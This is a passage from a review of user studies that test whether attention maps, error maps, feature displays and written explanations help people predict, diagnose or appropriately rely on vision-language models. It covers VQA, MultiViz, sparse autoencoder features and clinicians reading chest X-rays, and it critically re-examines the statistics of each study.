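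In the paper's example, the model is asked "What kind of truck is this?" about a picture of a dump truck and answers "pickup." The attention map highlights the truck, which suggests that nothing is wrong. The error map highlights the truck too, so a viewer can infer that the model may have attended to the right region and still misidentified the truck. If the error map had highlighted a corner of the sky, the viewer would have less reason to doubt the answer. On average, the error maps differed more between wrong and right answers than the attention maps did, with a relevance of 0.28 for wrong answers and 0.209 for right ones.

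In the final user study, four separate groups predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and five people in each group judged each question. The team collected 2,250 to 3,960 ratings per group.

| What people saw | Overall accuracy | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 57.18% | 64.02% | 49.31% |
| Basic attention map | 56.87% | 63.16% | 49.56% |
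| Best single head, plus error map | 60.00% | 59.53% | 60.42% |
| Predicted human attention, plus error map | 60.13% | 65.21% | 55.06% |

Ray and colleagues emphasise the 11-point gain on wrong answers in the third row, but accuracy on right answers fell by 4.5 points in the same group. People who saw these maps predicted failure more often for both right and wrong answers, which improves the score on wrong answers even if they can't tell the two apart. They did get slightly better at telling them apart, since the gain exceeds the loss. The same caution applies to the benefit that Alipour and colleagues found for wrong answers. The last row of the table is more convincing because both figures rose, although one rose by only about a point.

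The overall figures also need a small adjustment because they imply that the model was right on about 53.5% of the questions in the group without maps but only 47% in the group with the best single head. Weighting right and wrong answers equally removes this difference and leaves gains of 3.3 points for the best single head and 3.5 points for predicted human attention. The 95% confidence interval for the overall gain in the last row would run from about 0.7 to 5.2 points if every rating were independent. Ratings of the same question or by the same person are not independent, so the true interval is wider and could include zero.

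This makes the paper's main claim hard to understand. The abstract describes an improvement over the baselines "by an expected 30%", and the introduction mentions a 30% improvement in user accuracy. A 30% improvement on 57.18% would bring accuracy to about 74%, but people reached about 60%. That is a gain of about 3 percentage points, or 5% in relative terms. Counting only accuracy above the 50% expected from random guessing, the gain is about 41%. The paper gives no calculation that leads to 30%, so the user study's own figures are more reliable.

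The team's other main result is a correlation of more than 0.97 between its automatic measure of helpfulness and people's accuracy. The team drew subsets of questions on which people had done well or badly, grouped them by helpfulness and averaged within each group before calculating the correlation. Averaging removes most of the noise, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well the measure would predict people's performance on a particular map or with a new kind of display.

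### Explanation or confidence signal

An error map explains the failure predictor, not the model that answers the question. If the predictor has learned that questions about trucks at night often go wrong, the map will highlight the truck. It won't show that the answering model confuses dump trucks with pickups, or why. In the version with predicted human attention, neither picture showed the model's own attention weights. Ray and colleagues state that they aimed for helpfulness, not faithfulness.

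Their own check on the automatic measure supports this reading. They made a display that shows a blob in the centre of the image when the model is predicted to answer correctly and a random pattern when it is predicted to answer wrongly. This display scored 14.51 on their measure of helpfulness, compared with 4.93 for the real error maps, even though it contains no information about how the model processes the image. It only signals the predicted outcome, and a plain red or green light would presumably be easier to read.

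The failure predictor was about 70% accurate, while people who saw its error maps reached 60%. If the predictor was as accurate on the questions in the user study, people who were given its verdict ("probably wrong") and always followed it would have done better. Turning the verdict into a picture may therefore have lost most of its value. This is a guess, because the study had no group that saw only the verdict or the probability of failure. The confidence bars in the 2018 experiment don't settle this either, because they contained so little information.

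An experiment with newer models had a control of this kind. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge a vision-language model's answers without seeing the image, as a blind user might have to. The models in the paper were LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o. Participants read the question, the answer and the model's written explanation, and some also saw a quality score. The best-performing score multiplied two numbers. One was the share of the explanation's visual claims that GPT-4o confirmed against the image. The other measured how strongly the explanation supported the chosen answer over the alternatives.

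When people saw this score, their accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points on one of two datasets, excluding cases where they said they were unsure. Each condition had 30 participants and 300 judgements per dataset. The researchers then kept the scores the same but described them either as a check on visual details or just as "AI confidence", which made almost no difference. Scores that tracked the model's real accuracy more closely led to better decisions, while random scores were of little use. People seem to have used the number as a signal and paid little attention to what it measured.

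These participants could not see the image and read written explanations, so the result doesn't directly apply to error maps. But it shows that prediction scores can rise substantially without anyone learning how the model works.

Failure may also depend largely on the question. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that leading models share a small set of typical failures, and that a much simpler model can learn to predict from the image and question alone when they will fail and in which of 12 ways. An error map could likewise reflect mainly how hard an image is for models in general. Ray and colleagues' failure predictor also had access to the model's attention and answer scores, but their paper doesn't separate the contribution of these from that of the image and question.

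The simulation task would help to distinguish an explanation from a confidence signal, because people have to predict the model's specific answer. Someone who understands that the model calls every truck a pickup can predict that wrong answer, which they couldn't do from a low confidence score alone. Another option is to take the maps away after training and see whether people still predict better on new images. Chandrasekaran and colleagues did this with attention maps, Grad-CAM and confidence bars, and found no lasting benefit. Ray and colleagues did not have participants predict without the error maps after learning from them.

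### Judging what a model can do

A person may want to know which kinds of question a model handles badly, as well as whether it will fail on the next one. Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, had people rank a model's abilities and compared the rankings with its real performance. Each group saw one kind of explanation. Rankings were more accurate with explanations based on BERT, a transformer language model, and with those that used detected objects. But these results come from comparing two VQA models, and one model's abilities may have been easier to rank regardless of the explanations.

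Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested whether people could find a fault planted in VQA models. They gave the models some images in colour and others in greyscale, while participants always saw the colour version. They used only greyscale images that the model answered correctly in colour and wrongly without it, so the loss of colour caused every error. Half of the 160 participants saw only the answers, and half also saw the model's written explanations. All participants rated, from 1 to 5, the system's ability to recognise colours, shapes, materials and whole scenes, and also rated its general competence.

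All the ratings went up with explanations, although the team had expected explanations to expose the fault and lower the colour ratings. For the greyscale images, the average colour rating ranged from 1.69 to 1.84 without explanations, depending on the model and dataset, and from 1.93 to 2.36 with them. One reason is that the explanations often mentioned colours anyway. A model without colour input can still write that the trees are green, because trees usually are.

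Sieker and colleagues found a weak sign that people could tell the problem was colour. Participants rated colour somewhat lower than most other abilities, even without explanations. On one dataset of computer-generated scenes, explanations widened the gap between the shape and colour ratings for the NLX-GPT model from 0.39 to 1.02 points, but on photographs the gap narrowed slightly. Explanations may therefore have helped a few people single out colour, while also making a faulty system look more capable.

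The study tested textual explanations rather than attention maps, and it collected ratings without asking participants to predict the model's answers. Its models, including the system by Park and colleagues, were specially trained to justify their answers and were not general-purpose chatbots. The method would still suit attention maps very well. Because the researchers create the fault themselves, they know exactly what participants should discover, and they could ask them to predict the model's answers to new questions about colour.

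### Recent experiments

One recent system comes closer than ordinary attention maps to making right and wrong answers look different. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that answers questions about scanned pages, such as "What is the name of the University?" The model first makes a heatmap of the relevant parts of the page, then draws a box around the predicted location of the answer. The best-performing version crops the page to this box and produces the answer from the crop alone, so it can't read the answer elsewhere on the page if the box is in the wrong place.

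On one test set, the boxes covered 70% of the area containing the correct text when the model was right, and 13% when it was wrong. A viewer who predicts failure whenever the box misses the relevant text should therefore do quite well, unlike a viewer of the attention maps that Ray and colleagues studied. However, the restriction seems to make the model less accurate. On the same test set, the model scored 0.43 on a measure of how closely its answers match the correct text, where 1 is perfect. The ordinary version of the model it builds on scored 0.77, although that version also divided the page into eight times as many patches.

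In the user study, 17 people looked at six examples, each with the page, the question, the model's answer, the heatmap and the box. They recognised 88% of the right answers and 91% of the wrong ones. These scores are much higher than those in the older experiments, but the model was wrong in only two of the six examples, and there was no comparison group without explanations. People could also check an answer by reading the page, for example by seeing "Vanderbilt University" in a letterhead, so the study doesn't show how much the heatmap and box helped.

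Indrehus and colleagues also showed people six more examples without the model's answer and asked them to answer the questions using the heatmap and box. Participants answered correctly in 88% of cases where the model had been right and 15% where it had been wrong. The researchers take this as evidence that the explanations don't create false confidence, and participants were less confident in the cases where the model had been wrong. But a misplaced box may also have drawn people away from an answer they could have found on their own. A comparison group given only the page and the question would have shown whether this happened.

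Other new work tests whether people can read a display, which is easier. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people looked at heatmaps without knowing the text prompt behind them and chose the object class they thought the model was focusing on, much as workers did in the earlier Grad-CAM study.

None of these recent experiments repeats the 2018 comparison, in which people predicted a model's exact answers with and without a map. A repeat would need a format that suits free-form answers, such as one already used with text-only models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people predict how a model will answer a follow-up question, and the benefit of an explanation is how much more accurate they are with it than without it. With images, the follow-up could use an altered photograph. After seeing a map for the green umbrella and the brick wall,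 Ana would predict the model's answer for a version of the photograph in which the wall is blue.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether explanations from two Qwen text models helped five AI simulators, used in place of human participants, to predict the models' behaviour. The models' ordinary explanations did not help. After the models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped the weaker simulators but misled the stronger ones, because they often contained specific, confident claims that were wrong. If the value of an explanation depends this much on who reads it, results from AI simulators are weak evidence about people.

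## Studies of people naming features and diagnosing errors

People can learn to predict a model's answers without knowing what any of its internal features respond to. In the MultiViz paper (posted in 2022, revised in 2023), Liang and colleagues tested that knowledge more directly by asking people to name features of LXMERT. In separate studies, they asked people to predict the model's answers and say where its errors came from. No one appears to have repeated these studies with a newer vision-language model.

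### Naming features from examples and highlights

Fifteen people, in three groups of five, wrote down what each of 12 features stood for and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. All had or were studying for a science or technology degree and knew the basics of machine learning. An instructor went through a practice feature with each person. The first group saw a single, randomly chosen image and question, with highlights on the parts that activated the feature. The second group also saw the three inputs that activated the feature most and the three that activated it least. The third group saw the same inputs as the second, with highlights on all of them.

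| What people saw | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One input with highlights | 0.18 | 1.74 |
| The same, plus examples without highlights | 0.60 | 3.67 |
| The same, plus highlights on the examples | 0.69 | 4.50 |

The examples accounted for 0.42 of the 0.51 rise in agreement and 70% of the rise in confidence. Part of those gains comes from the weak starting point, because a randomly chosen input may barely activate the feature, in which case its highlights mean very little.

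Adding highlights to the examples raised agreement (alpha) by only 0.09, and one feature may account for more than half of that. For this feature, people who saw a single input answered "mirror", "brushing teeth", "bathroom", "material" and "none". With examples, three out of five people said the feature was about questions of material, and two wrote something like "household objects". With highlights on words such as "counter", "countertop" and "wall", all five chose material. Five people form ten pairs, so the number of matching pairs rose from 4 to 10. If people would disagree by chance about 90% of the time, which is plausible with this many different names, this increase alone would raise alpha by about 0.06.

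Agreement and confidence are only indirect measures of accuracy, and the scoring allowed some vagueness. The team sorted all 180 names into 29 concepts by hand, grouping "t-shirts" and "things to wear" under "clothes". If a feature responds only to t-shirts, this scoring counts a correct name and an overly broad one as agreement. Even with this leniency, alpha in the best group stayed below the usual threshold of 0.8, although all five people in that group agreed completely on 7 of the 12 features.

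This study made its highlights with LIME, an attribution method that alters the input, and didn't test attention maps. The small gain is therefore evidence about attribution maps.

### Predicting answers with the full display

In the simulation study, Liang and colleagues gave people a web page about each input and asked them what the model had answered. Besides LXMERT, they used a model that classifies films by genre from posters and plot summaries, and one that classifies speakers in videos as positive or negative. Each row of the table is a setting that adds something to the one above, and three people worked under each setting.

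| What people saw | LXMERT (VQA) | Film genre | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights on each kind of input | 55.0% | 50.0% | 71.7% |
| Plus links between kinds of input | 65.0% | 53.7% | 76.7% |
| Plus highlights for the main features | 61.7% | 56.7% | 78.3% |
| Plus examples that activate those features | 71.7% | 61.7% | 100% |
| Plus the weight of each feature | 81.7% | 65.0% | 100% |

The paper's text mentions 21 participants, but its table covers 15 because it leaves out two extra settings with three people each. People scored 51.7% when they saw the feature weights and the highlights for the features on the input itself, and 71.7% when they saw the weights and the most strongly activating examples, with highlights. As in the naming study, examples from elsewhere in the dataset seem to help more than further highlights on the input.

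For LXMERT, the scores in the table correspond to 33, 39, 37, 43 and 49 correct predictions out of 60. If the predictions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the total gain would run from about 11 to 43 percentage points. The changes from one setting to the next are far too small to interpret, since a difference of six predictions among three people could easily be due to chance. The team later extended the test of the full display to 100 questions and got 80%, which makes that score more reliable. They did not do this for the other settings, so the comparison between settings is still based on 20 questions.

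Participants chose from a printed list of answers, which is much easier than naming one of LXMERT's roughly three thousand possible answers. The sheet had 22 questions, including two for practice. Of the 22, 20 had four options (such as cat, dog, horse or cow) and two had only two, so random guessing would score about 27%.

The study had no group that saw only the photograph, the question and the options, which would have been a better baseline. People can often work out the right answer from the photograph, and LXMERT is often right. The paper's figures on colour errors imply that it answers about 69% of VQA questions correctly, though the study left out yes/no questions, so LXMERT's accuracy on these 20 questions may have been different. Still, the 55% in the first row may be no better than what people would have managed without highlights.

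The display could also reveal LXMERT's answer. The highlights explain the score of that answer, and the page shows the five features with the highest weights for it. If LXMERT answered "dog", those features probably respond to dogs, so the examples that activate them most will tend to be photographs of dogs. A participant who sees many photographs of dogs will pick "dog" from the list without needing to understand anything else.

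The sentiment results look very much like this. With only two possible answers, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 100% once the examples appeared, and all three people got all 20 clips right, probably because the examples showed speakers who were plainly positive or negative.

One defence of the method is that an explanation should carry information about the answer, and the features with high weights are part of how the model computes it. The study does not show whether people could predict the answer to a new question before anyone had built a page from that answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested people on new images after training them with maps and found no benefit, but their maps came without examples of what the features respond to.

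### Assigning errors to a stage

In another study, participants looked at a model's errors and chose one of three causes for each. In a perception error, the model fails to recognise something in the image or the text. In an interaction error, it fails to connect a word with the right region of the image. In a prediction error, it does both correctly but still gives the wrong answer.

Liang and colleagues used 23 errors by LXMERT and 10 by an older attention network on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with simple shapes. For each model, five people had the full display and five saw only the input, the model's answer and the correct answer. People with the display could also pick words in the question and request a map of the regions that interacted with those words, computed from second-order gradients.

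With the display, agreement rose from 0.14 to 0.60 for LXMERT and from 0.05 to 0.67 for the CLEVR network. Confidence rose from 2.15 to 4.21 and from 2.72 to 4.12, respectively. Low scores would be expected without the display, because the image and the answers do not show what happened inside the model. People guessed a perception error when an object looked hard to see, and a prediction error when the question seemed complicated.

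With the display, people could diagnose errors by elimination. In one case, LXMERT's object detector had drawn a box around a pizza, and the map for the word "pizza" highlighted that box. All five participants concluded that perception and interaction had worked, so the error was in prediction. People using this method will agree whether or not the map is faithful, so the quality of their diagnosis depends on the map.

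The team checked this with MDETR, a newer model than the CLEVR network. MDETR answers 99.5% of CLEVR questions correctly, so they assumed that it connects phrases with the right objects. Across 52 phrases, the most strongly highlighted object was the right one in 55.8% of cases, and the right object was among the top two in 80.7%. If the assumption holds, someone who looks at the top two objects would wrongly report an interaction error about one time in five.

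The maps were less accurate on ordinary photographs. For ViLT, a transformer that matches images and captions, they marked the right object 44% of the time, compared with 34% for random matching. For CLIP, the figure was 35%. The team reports no such check for LXMERT, the model used in the larger of the two diagnosis studies.

### A swapped colour channel

The best evidence that feature displays are useful in practice comes from a bug that Liang and colleagues found in a widely used version of LXMERT. They first fitted a simple formula that predicts from the features whether LXMERT's answer is wrong, and took the five features most strongly associated with errors. Three people inspected these with MultiViz and found that two of the features consistently responded to questions about colour.

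This led the team to look at colour questions, where the model did poorly on blue. When either the correct answer or the model's answer was "blue", the model was right only 5.5% of the time. These cases made up 8.8% of all its errors. In the paper's examples, it answers "orange" for a blue object and "blue" for an orange one.

The team then read the source code, including the code for the separate detector that finds objects for LXMERT. Digital images store each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue, but the code that prepared images for the detector swapped red and blue. This turned a typical orange, with values of 255 for red, 165 for green and 0 for blue, into a bright sky blue, with values of 0, 165 and 255. Someone who knows about the swap can predict many of the model's wrong answers, which is a good sign of understanding.

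Before they found the bug, the team had tried to fix the problem with extra training. They selected 500 questions and used them to retrain LXMERT's last layer. Accuracy on blue-related questions changed as follows:

| How the 500 questions were chosen | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| At random | +1.4 |
| The model was least certain of its answer | 0.0 |
| Strong activation of two features unrelated to colour | +2.5 |
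| Strong activation of one colour feature and one other | +27.5 |
| Strong activation of both colour features | +30.5 |

Features that people had linked to colour picked out useful training questions, and other features did not. This is better evidence that the name "colour" was right than agreement between participants, because it tests the name against a later result. Choosing questions by the model's uncertainty failed because the model assigned high confidence to its wrong answers about colour.

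The display may not have been necessary. A table of accuracy for each answer would have shown a serious problem with the answer "blue", and a search for questions containing "what color" might have found equally good training examples. The team didn't try either method.

They also say that MultiViz helped them locate the fault at the prediction stage and rule out perception and interaction. This seems to be wrong. The swap happened before the detector processed the image, so under their own definitions it caused a perception error. The mistake is understandable, because the maps highlighted the right objects but could not show that the detector had received them in the wrong colour. This colour error is the only error in the paper with a known cause, and the three-stage diagnosis assigned it to the wrong stage. That is a good reason not to read the agreement scores in the error study as accuracy.

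### Case reports by developers

Other visualisation tools come with case reports instead of user studies. *VL-InterpreT* (Aflalo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents an interactive display of attention in vision-language transformers. A user can choose a layer and head, then click on a word to see which parts of the image it is linked to, or click on an image patch to see the words linked to it. It also summarises the heads, so that a user can find, for instance, the head whose map for a person best matches that person's outline.

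They tested KD-VLP, a transformer, on film scenes and on questions that require searching for information. In two cases it gave the wrong colour. When asked about some clothing, it answered "white", and the map highlighted white feathers instead of a maroon dress. When asked about olives, it answered "yellow", and the map highlighted a yellow vegetable in the same dish. The paper suggests that the model had picked the wrong object and named its colour.

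The maps alone don't establish this, though it may be true. Both come from one head, which the team chose for its strong attention between text and image. The model might also have said "white" because white is a common answer to questions about clothes. If the feathers were changed to green and the answer became "green", the explanation would be much more plausible. The latest version of the tool lets users edit images and text in this way, but neither case report includes such a test.

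*LVLM-Interpret* (Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to larger models and did include edits. Its examples use LLaVA-v1.5-7b. The tool shows raw attention, a version of Chefer and colleagues' relevance maps, and a graph of the image tokens that may have led to a particular word.

LLaVA agreed that the door of a garbage truck in a photograph was open or closed, whichever the question suggested. The relevance scores were higher for the text than for the image. In another example, the model said that a man's shirt was yellow however the question was phrased, and its answer changed with the colour when the researchers recoloured the shirt purple or green. In this example, the scores were higher for the image.

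The change in the answer is the convincing part of both examples, and anyone could observe it without a map. The relevance scores would add something if users could predict from them which answers depend on the wording. Stan and colleagues suggest that they can, but two examples aren't enough to show it. One could test this by computing the scores for a few hundred questions, rephrasing each question, and comparing how often the answer changes when the text scores are high and when they are low.

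A developer's demonstration can show that a display has pointed to a real fault at least once, if something other than the display confirms the fault. The source code confirmed the swapped colours, and the rephrased question confirmed the fault in the truck example, but nothing comparable confirms the story about the feathers. We can learn very little from demonstrations about how often a display misleads, because developers choose which cases to publish. Developers also know the tool and the model far better than most users would, so their success may not carry over to those users.

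### Judging features from sparse autoencoders

Much recent work uses sparse autoencoders to find features that are easier to name than single neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge such features from CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model, to test whether an automatic score of how focused a feature is agrees with human judgement.

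The score compares every pair of images in a large collection:

score = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Here aₙ is how strongly image n activates the feature, on a scale from 0 to 1, and sₙₘ is how similar a separate image network finds images n and m. Suppose two photographs of koalas activate a feature fully and have a similarity of 0.9, while a photograph of a bus activates it half as much and has a similarity of 0.2 to each koala photograph. The score is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.55. Without the bus it would be 0.9. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead, but this would give almost zero for any feature that is active on only a few images, so the published scores presumably come from the version used here.

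In the user study, 71 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared 1,000 pairs of features. For each pair, they saw two grids, each with the 16 images that most activated one feature, and answered the question "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" Three people judged each pair, and their majority answer matched the automatic score in 79% of cases. When the two features had almost equal scores, agreement was 56%, close to chance. When the scores differed most, it was 93.5% according to the paper's text and 100% according to its appendix.

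By this score, features from sparse autoencoders are far more focused than the original neurons. But the examples in such papers tend to come from the top of the range. In one autoencoder with four times as many features as the original layer had neurons, the best feature scored 0.89 and the average feature 0.23, compared with an average of about 0.01 for the original neurons. Someone who browses the features at random will therefore find many that are still hard to name.

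The workers judged whether 16 images looked alike. They never named a feature, and the grids had no highlights. Similarity among the images is probably necessary for a good name but does not guarantee one. For example, 16 photographs of koalas in trees look very similar, but the feature could respond to koalas, grey fur or eucalyptus leaves.

Pach and colleagues also tested features by changing them. They attached the autoencoder to the part of LLaVA that processes images, gave the model a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they turned up a feature they had linked to pencils, the poem became increasingly about pencils. They repeated the test with 1,000 features and one-word answers, measuring how similar each answer was to the images that most activated the feature. The average similarity rose from 0.212 to 0.259, on a scale where unrelated words and images score 0.185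 and correct pairs 0.283. The features therefore affect what the model writes, roughly in line with their top images. This method can check a name such as "pencil" without relying on anyone's opinion of the images.

Two other papers are relevant to how far the method can be trusted. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) also uses human judgement to check an automatic score, which measures whether a feature means the same thing in two kinds of data. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) found that, on an automatic measure of interpretability, features from sparse autoencoders scored higher than single neurons, but those from K-means, a much older method of sorting data into clusters, scored higher still.

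### Testing names on new inputs

Because models have thousands of features, researchers increasingly use programs to name them. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) names each feature after the words that activate it most, from a vocabulary of 98,619. One feature responds to images of British currency, buildings and food, but its top words are mostly the names of cities, so a person still has to come up with the name "British". *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses language models to propose and evaluate the names.

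People have usually checked such names by looking at the inputs that activate a feature most. For *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), three raters per neuron saw the ten most strongly activating images and said how well a proposed description fitted. On average, they agreed with the descriptions. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this method measures only recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that fit the name. The method doesn't test whether other inputs that fit the name also activate the neuron.

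For example, suppose that 200 of 1,000 images show animals, 20 of those 200 show dogs, and a feature is fully active for the dog images and inactive for the rest. The name "animal" fits all ten top images, so raters would give it the highest score, even though the feature is inactive for 180 of the 200 animal images. The feature's activation has a correlation of only 0.29 with whether an image contains an animal, compared with 1 for whether it contains a dog.

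Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used this correlation to score names across all inputs. Raters only had to say whether the named thing was in an image, not judge the neuron. Doing this for every image would cost about $600 per name. The method is also very sensitive to raters' mistakes. Raters were wrong about 13% of the time, so in the collection above they would correctly mark about 17 of the 20 dogs, but also wrongly mark about 127 of the other 980 images as containing dogs.

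The researchers lowered the cost by mainly showing people the images that would affect the result most, and correcting the calculation for this selection. They accounted for mistakes by combining several people's answers with an estimate of how likely each answer was to be wrong. Together these steps reduced the cost of their whole study from $108,000 to $720. The best names came from a method that describes a neuron as a weighted mixture, such as three parts dog and two parts cat. The researchers tested two image-only models and used names generated by programs. The study therefore shows how to score a name, but it doesn't test whether a visualisation helps a person find one.

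Another test checks whether people can recognize what activates a feature without naming it. As *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes it, people look at images that activate a feature strongly and images that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) applied this test to nine models, including some vision-language models, with 80 features from each. More capable models were not necessarily easier to understand, and features within the same model differed greatly. The 2026 paper extends the test to features from sparse autoencoders and to newer models.

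This test has a correct answer, which the studies of agreement lacked, but its difficulty depends on the new images. Ana, who called a feature "red umbrellas" when it tracked the amount of red in the whole image, would easily choose a large red umbrella over a photograph of a snowy field, and she would be right despite having the wrong name. A better pair would be a red brick wall with no umbrella and a small red umbrella on a lawn. Ana would choose the umbrella, but the wall activates the feature more.

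Highlights might help her. If faithful maps of the earlier examples had marked red cars and red flowers in the background as well as the umbrellas, she could have worked out that the umbrella was incidental. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Pach and colleagues tested whether highlights change how people choose between new inputs.

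## Experiments on trust and joint decisions

A person can use a model well without being able to name any of its features, as long as they know when to accept its output and when to ignore it. Experiments on appropriate reliance measure how often people follow correct advice and how often they override wrong advice. A display that only makes the model more persuasive will raise the first rate and lower the second. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, treats trust as a subjective measure and lists over-reliance and under-reliance among the objective ones.

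### Guessing a secret image

In *Can You Explain That?*, Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019) turned visual question answering (VQA) into a version of Twenty Questions. The player sees a set of similar photographs and has to work out which one is the secret image by typing questions, which a VQA model answers about that image. In the main experiment, players started each game with 10 points, lost one for every question and scored nothing if they guessed wrong. The model combined two designs from 2017, applied attention to both image regions and detected objects, and chose from 3,000 possible answers.

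To win, a player has to consider how the model would answer questions about each photograph, including when it would be wrong. In one game, the model answered that the secret image contained a toilet. The fourth photograph showed one prominently, so a player who simply trusted the answer would have picked it. But the explanations suggested that the model also detected a toilet in the fifth photograph, probably because it had mistaken a sink or bathtub for one. The player asked whether there was a sink and went on to win.

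Ray and colleagues tried three kinds of explanation: attention maps, a list of objects and scenes the model had recognised, and a list of five questions similar in meaning to the player's, with the model's answers. The third kind let players check whether the model's answers were consistent.

In the first experiment, about 60 people in six teams played 206 games with 20 photographs each, and could spend two extra points per question to see explanations. Teams won 47% of the games in which they used explanations at least once and 28% of those in which they never did. Their use of explanations rose over time, from 61.2% of games in the first half to 91.3% in the second.

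That pattern undermines the comparison. Judging by the percentages, 40 of the 49 games without explanations took place in the first half, when players had less practice. The explanations also gave players extra clues, because the object list and the five related answers described only the secret image. A player who bought them got several more facts about that image for each question, which could help people win more often without learning anything about when the model goes wrong.

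The second experiment was better controlled. Sixty-nine workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk played 1,469 games with five photographs each, and the explanations now covered all five. Each worker saw only one kind of explanation or none. Workers who saw explanations alternated between five games without them and five games with them.

| Explanation | Games won with it | Games won by the same group without it |
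|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | 66.7% | 64.9% |
| Related questions and answers | 71.5% | 64.5% |
| Both | 69.0% | 63.3% |

The paper reports larger improvements of 5.5, 10.3 and 7.9 percentage points, but it measures them against a different baseline, the average result of all workers in their first session, when nobody had any practice. Against this baseline, the improvements with related answers and with both explanations were statistically significant, but the improvement with attention maps alone was not.

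The order of sessions also favoured the explanations, because the session without them always came first. The researchers found no clear practice effect in the group that never saw explanations, but the attention group may have improved with practice. If its sessions were equally long, the table and the first-session result of 62.1% imply that this group won about 68% of its games in the third session, without maps, which is slightly more than it won with them.

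The experiment could easily have missed a benefit of several points from attention maps in the game. If the four groups played about equally many games, the margin of error for comparing a group with itself would be around ±10 points, even if every game were independent. The 7-point difference for related answers is also within that margin, although they have a plausible advantage over maps because they state what the model would say about each photograph. That is close to what the player needs to know, and the player would have to infer it from a map.

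### When the answers in the game were wrong

Ray and colleagues also had other workers judge the model's answers and explanations for the secret image. Without explanations, players won far fewer games when most of the answers were wrong. Players did significantly better in such games if they had received at least one explanation that the judges rated above "indifferent" (p = 0.013). The researchers conclude that a few correct explanations helped players recognise doubtful answers and ask follow-up questions.

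This may be right, but the comparison leaves out all the games in which every explanation was poor. Players can't choose to receive only good explanations, so a fair test would compare all games with explanations to all games without. Games with a good explanation may also have had secret images that the model handled better, or more questions and so more chances for one explanation to be good. The omitted games matter because, in the paper's own results, incorrect explanations lowered the win rate, sometimes severely, and correct ones did not reliably raise it.

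Players rated the explanations after each question, before they knew whether they would win. They won more often when they had rated the explanations as excellent, which suggests they had some sense of which explanations to use. But a player already close to the solution might also have given higher ratings. The experiment by Alipour and colleagues gives another reason for caution, because people who rated its explanations as more helpful made worse predictions when the model was wrong.

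### Clinicians and chest X-rays

Medical imaging is well suited to testing maps because the user has relevant knowledge and a mistake can be serious. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 cases. For each case, they saw the X-ray, some patient information and one finding suggested by a model, such as pneumonia, and then said whether the finding was absent, maybe present or definitely present.

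Each participant worked through 20 cases without explanations, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The team told participants that the suggestions in each set came from a different model, so that a bad experience with one display would not affect the next. In fact, they all came from the same image classifier. The saliency maps, made with Grad-CAM, showed on a coarse 7-by-7 grid which parts of the X-ray contributed to the classifier's finding. A transformer attached to the classifier wrote the text explanations. The researchers selected the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were correct.

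Three radiologists had already judged the suggestions and rated the factual correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7. Factual correctness differs from faithfulness, because a map that highlights the wrong part of a lung may accurately show how the classifier reached its finding but would still get a low rating.

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Differences appeared when the team analyzed cases with correct advice separately from cases with wrong advice. The figures below come from a statistical model that accounts for differences in participants' skill and in the difficulty of the X-rays.

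When the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with maps, and 7.3 points less accurate with text than with both. Text did the most harm when the advice was wrong but the explanation was factually good. In these cases, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong advice than without an explanation. In one such case, the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs and supported this with explanations that the radiologists rated highly.

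When the advice was correct but the explanation was poor, however, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with maps, because they tended to accept the advice anyway. Overall, text made people somewhat more likely to agree with the model (67.3% of cases, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions), which helped or hurt them depending on whether the advice was correct.

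Maps were useful in a different way, because a poor map could serve as a warning. When participants correctly rejected the model's suggestion, they rated less factually correct maps as more useful. A fluent sentence can make a weak case sound reasonable, but a heatmap over an irrelevant part of the chest is easy to recognise as a bad sign.

Both kinds of explanation worked best when their quality matched that of the advice, with good explanations for correct suggestions and poor ones for wrong suggestions. In these cases, participants were more accurate with a map and text together than with no explanation (by 6.3 points), text alone (by 7.1 points) or a map alone (by 4.5 points). When the quality did not match, maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. The benefit of the combined display in matching cases remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but some other effects did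 not.

Clinicians cannot tell whether a case is a matching one, so the benefit in practice depends on how often explanations look worse when the advice is wrong. Kayser and colleagues chose their cases to include every level of explanation quality about equally often. This helped them study the effect of quality, but the overall result may not carry over to a hospital. In their data, explanation quality was strongly related to whether the advice was correct. If matching cases are more common in ordinary use than in the experiment, the combined display might help overall.

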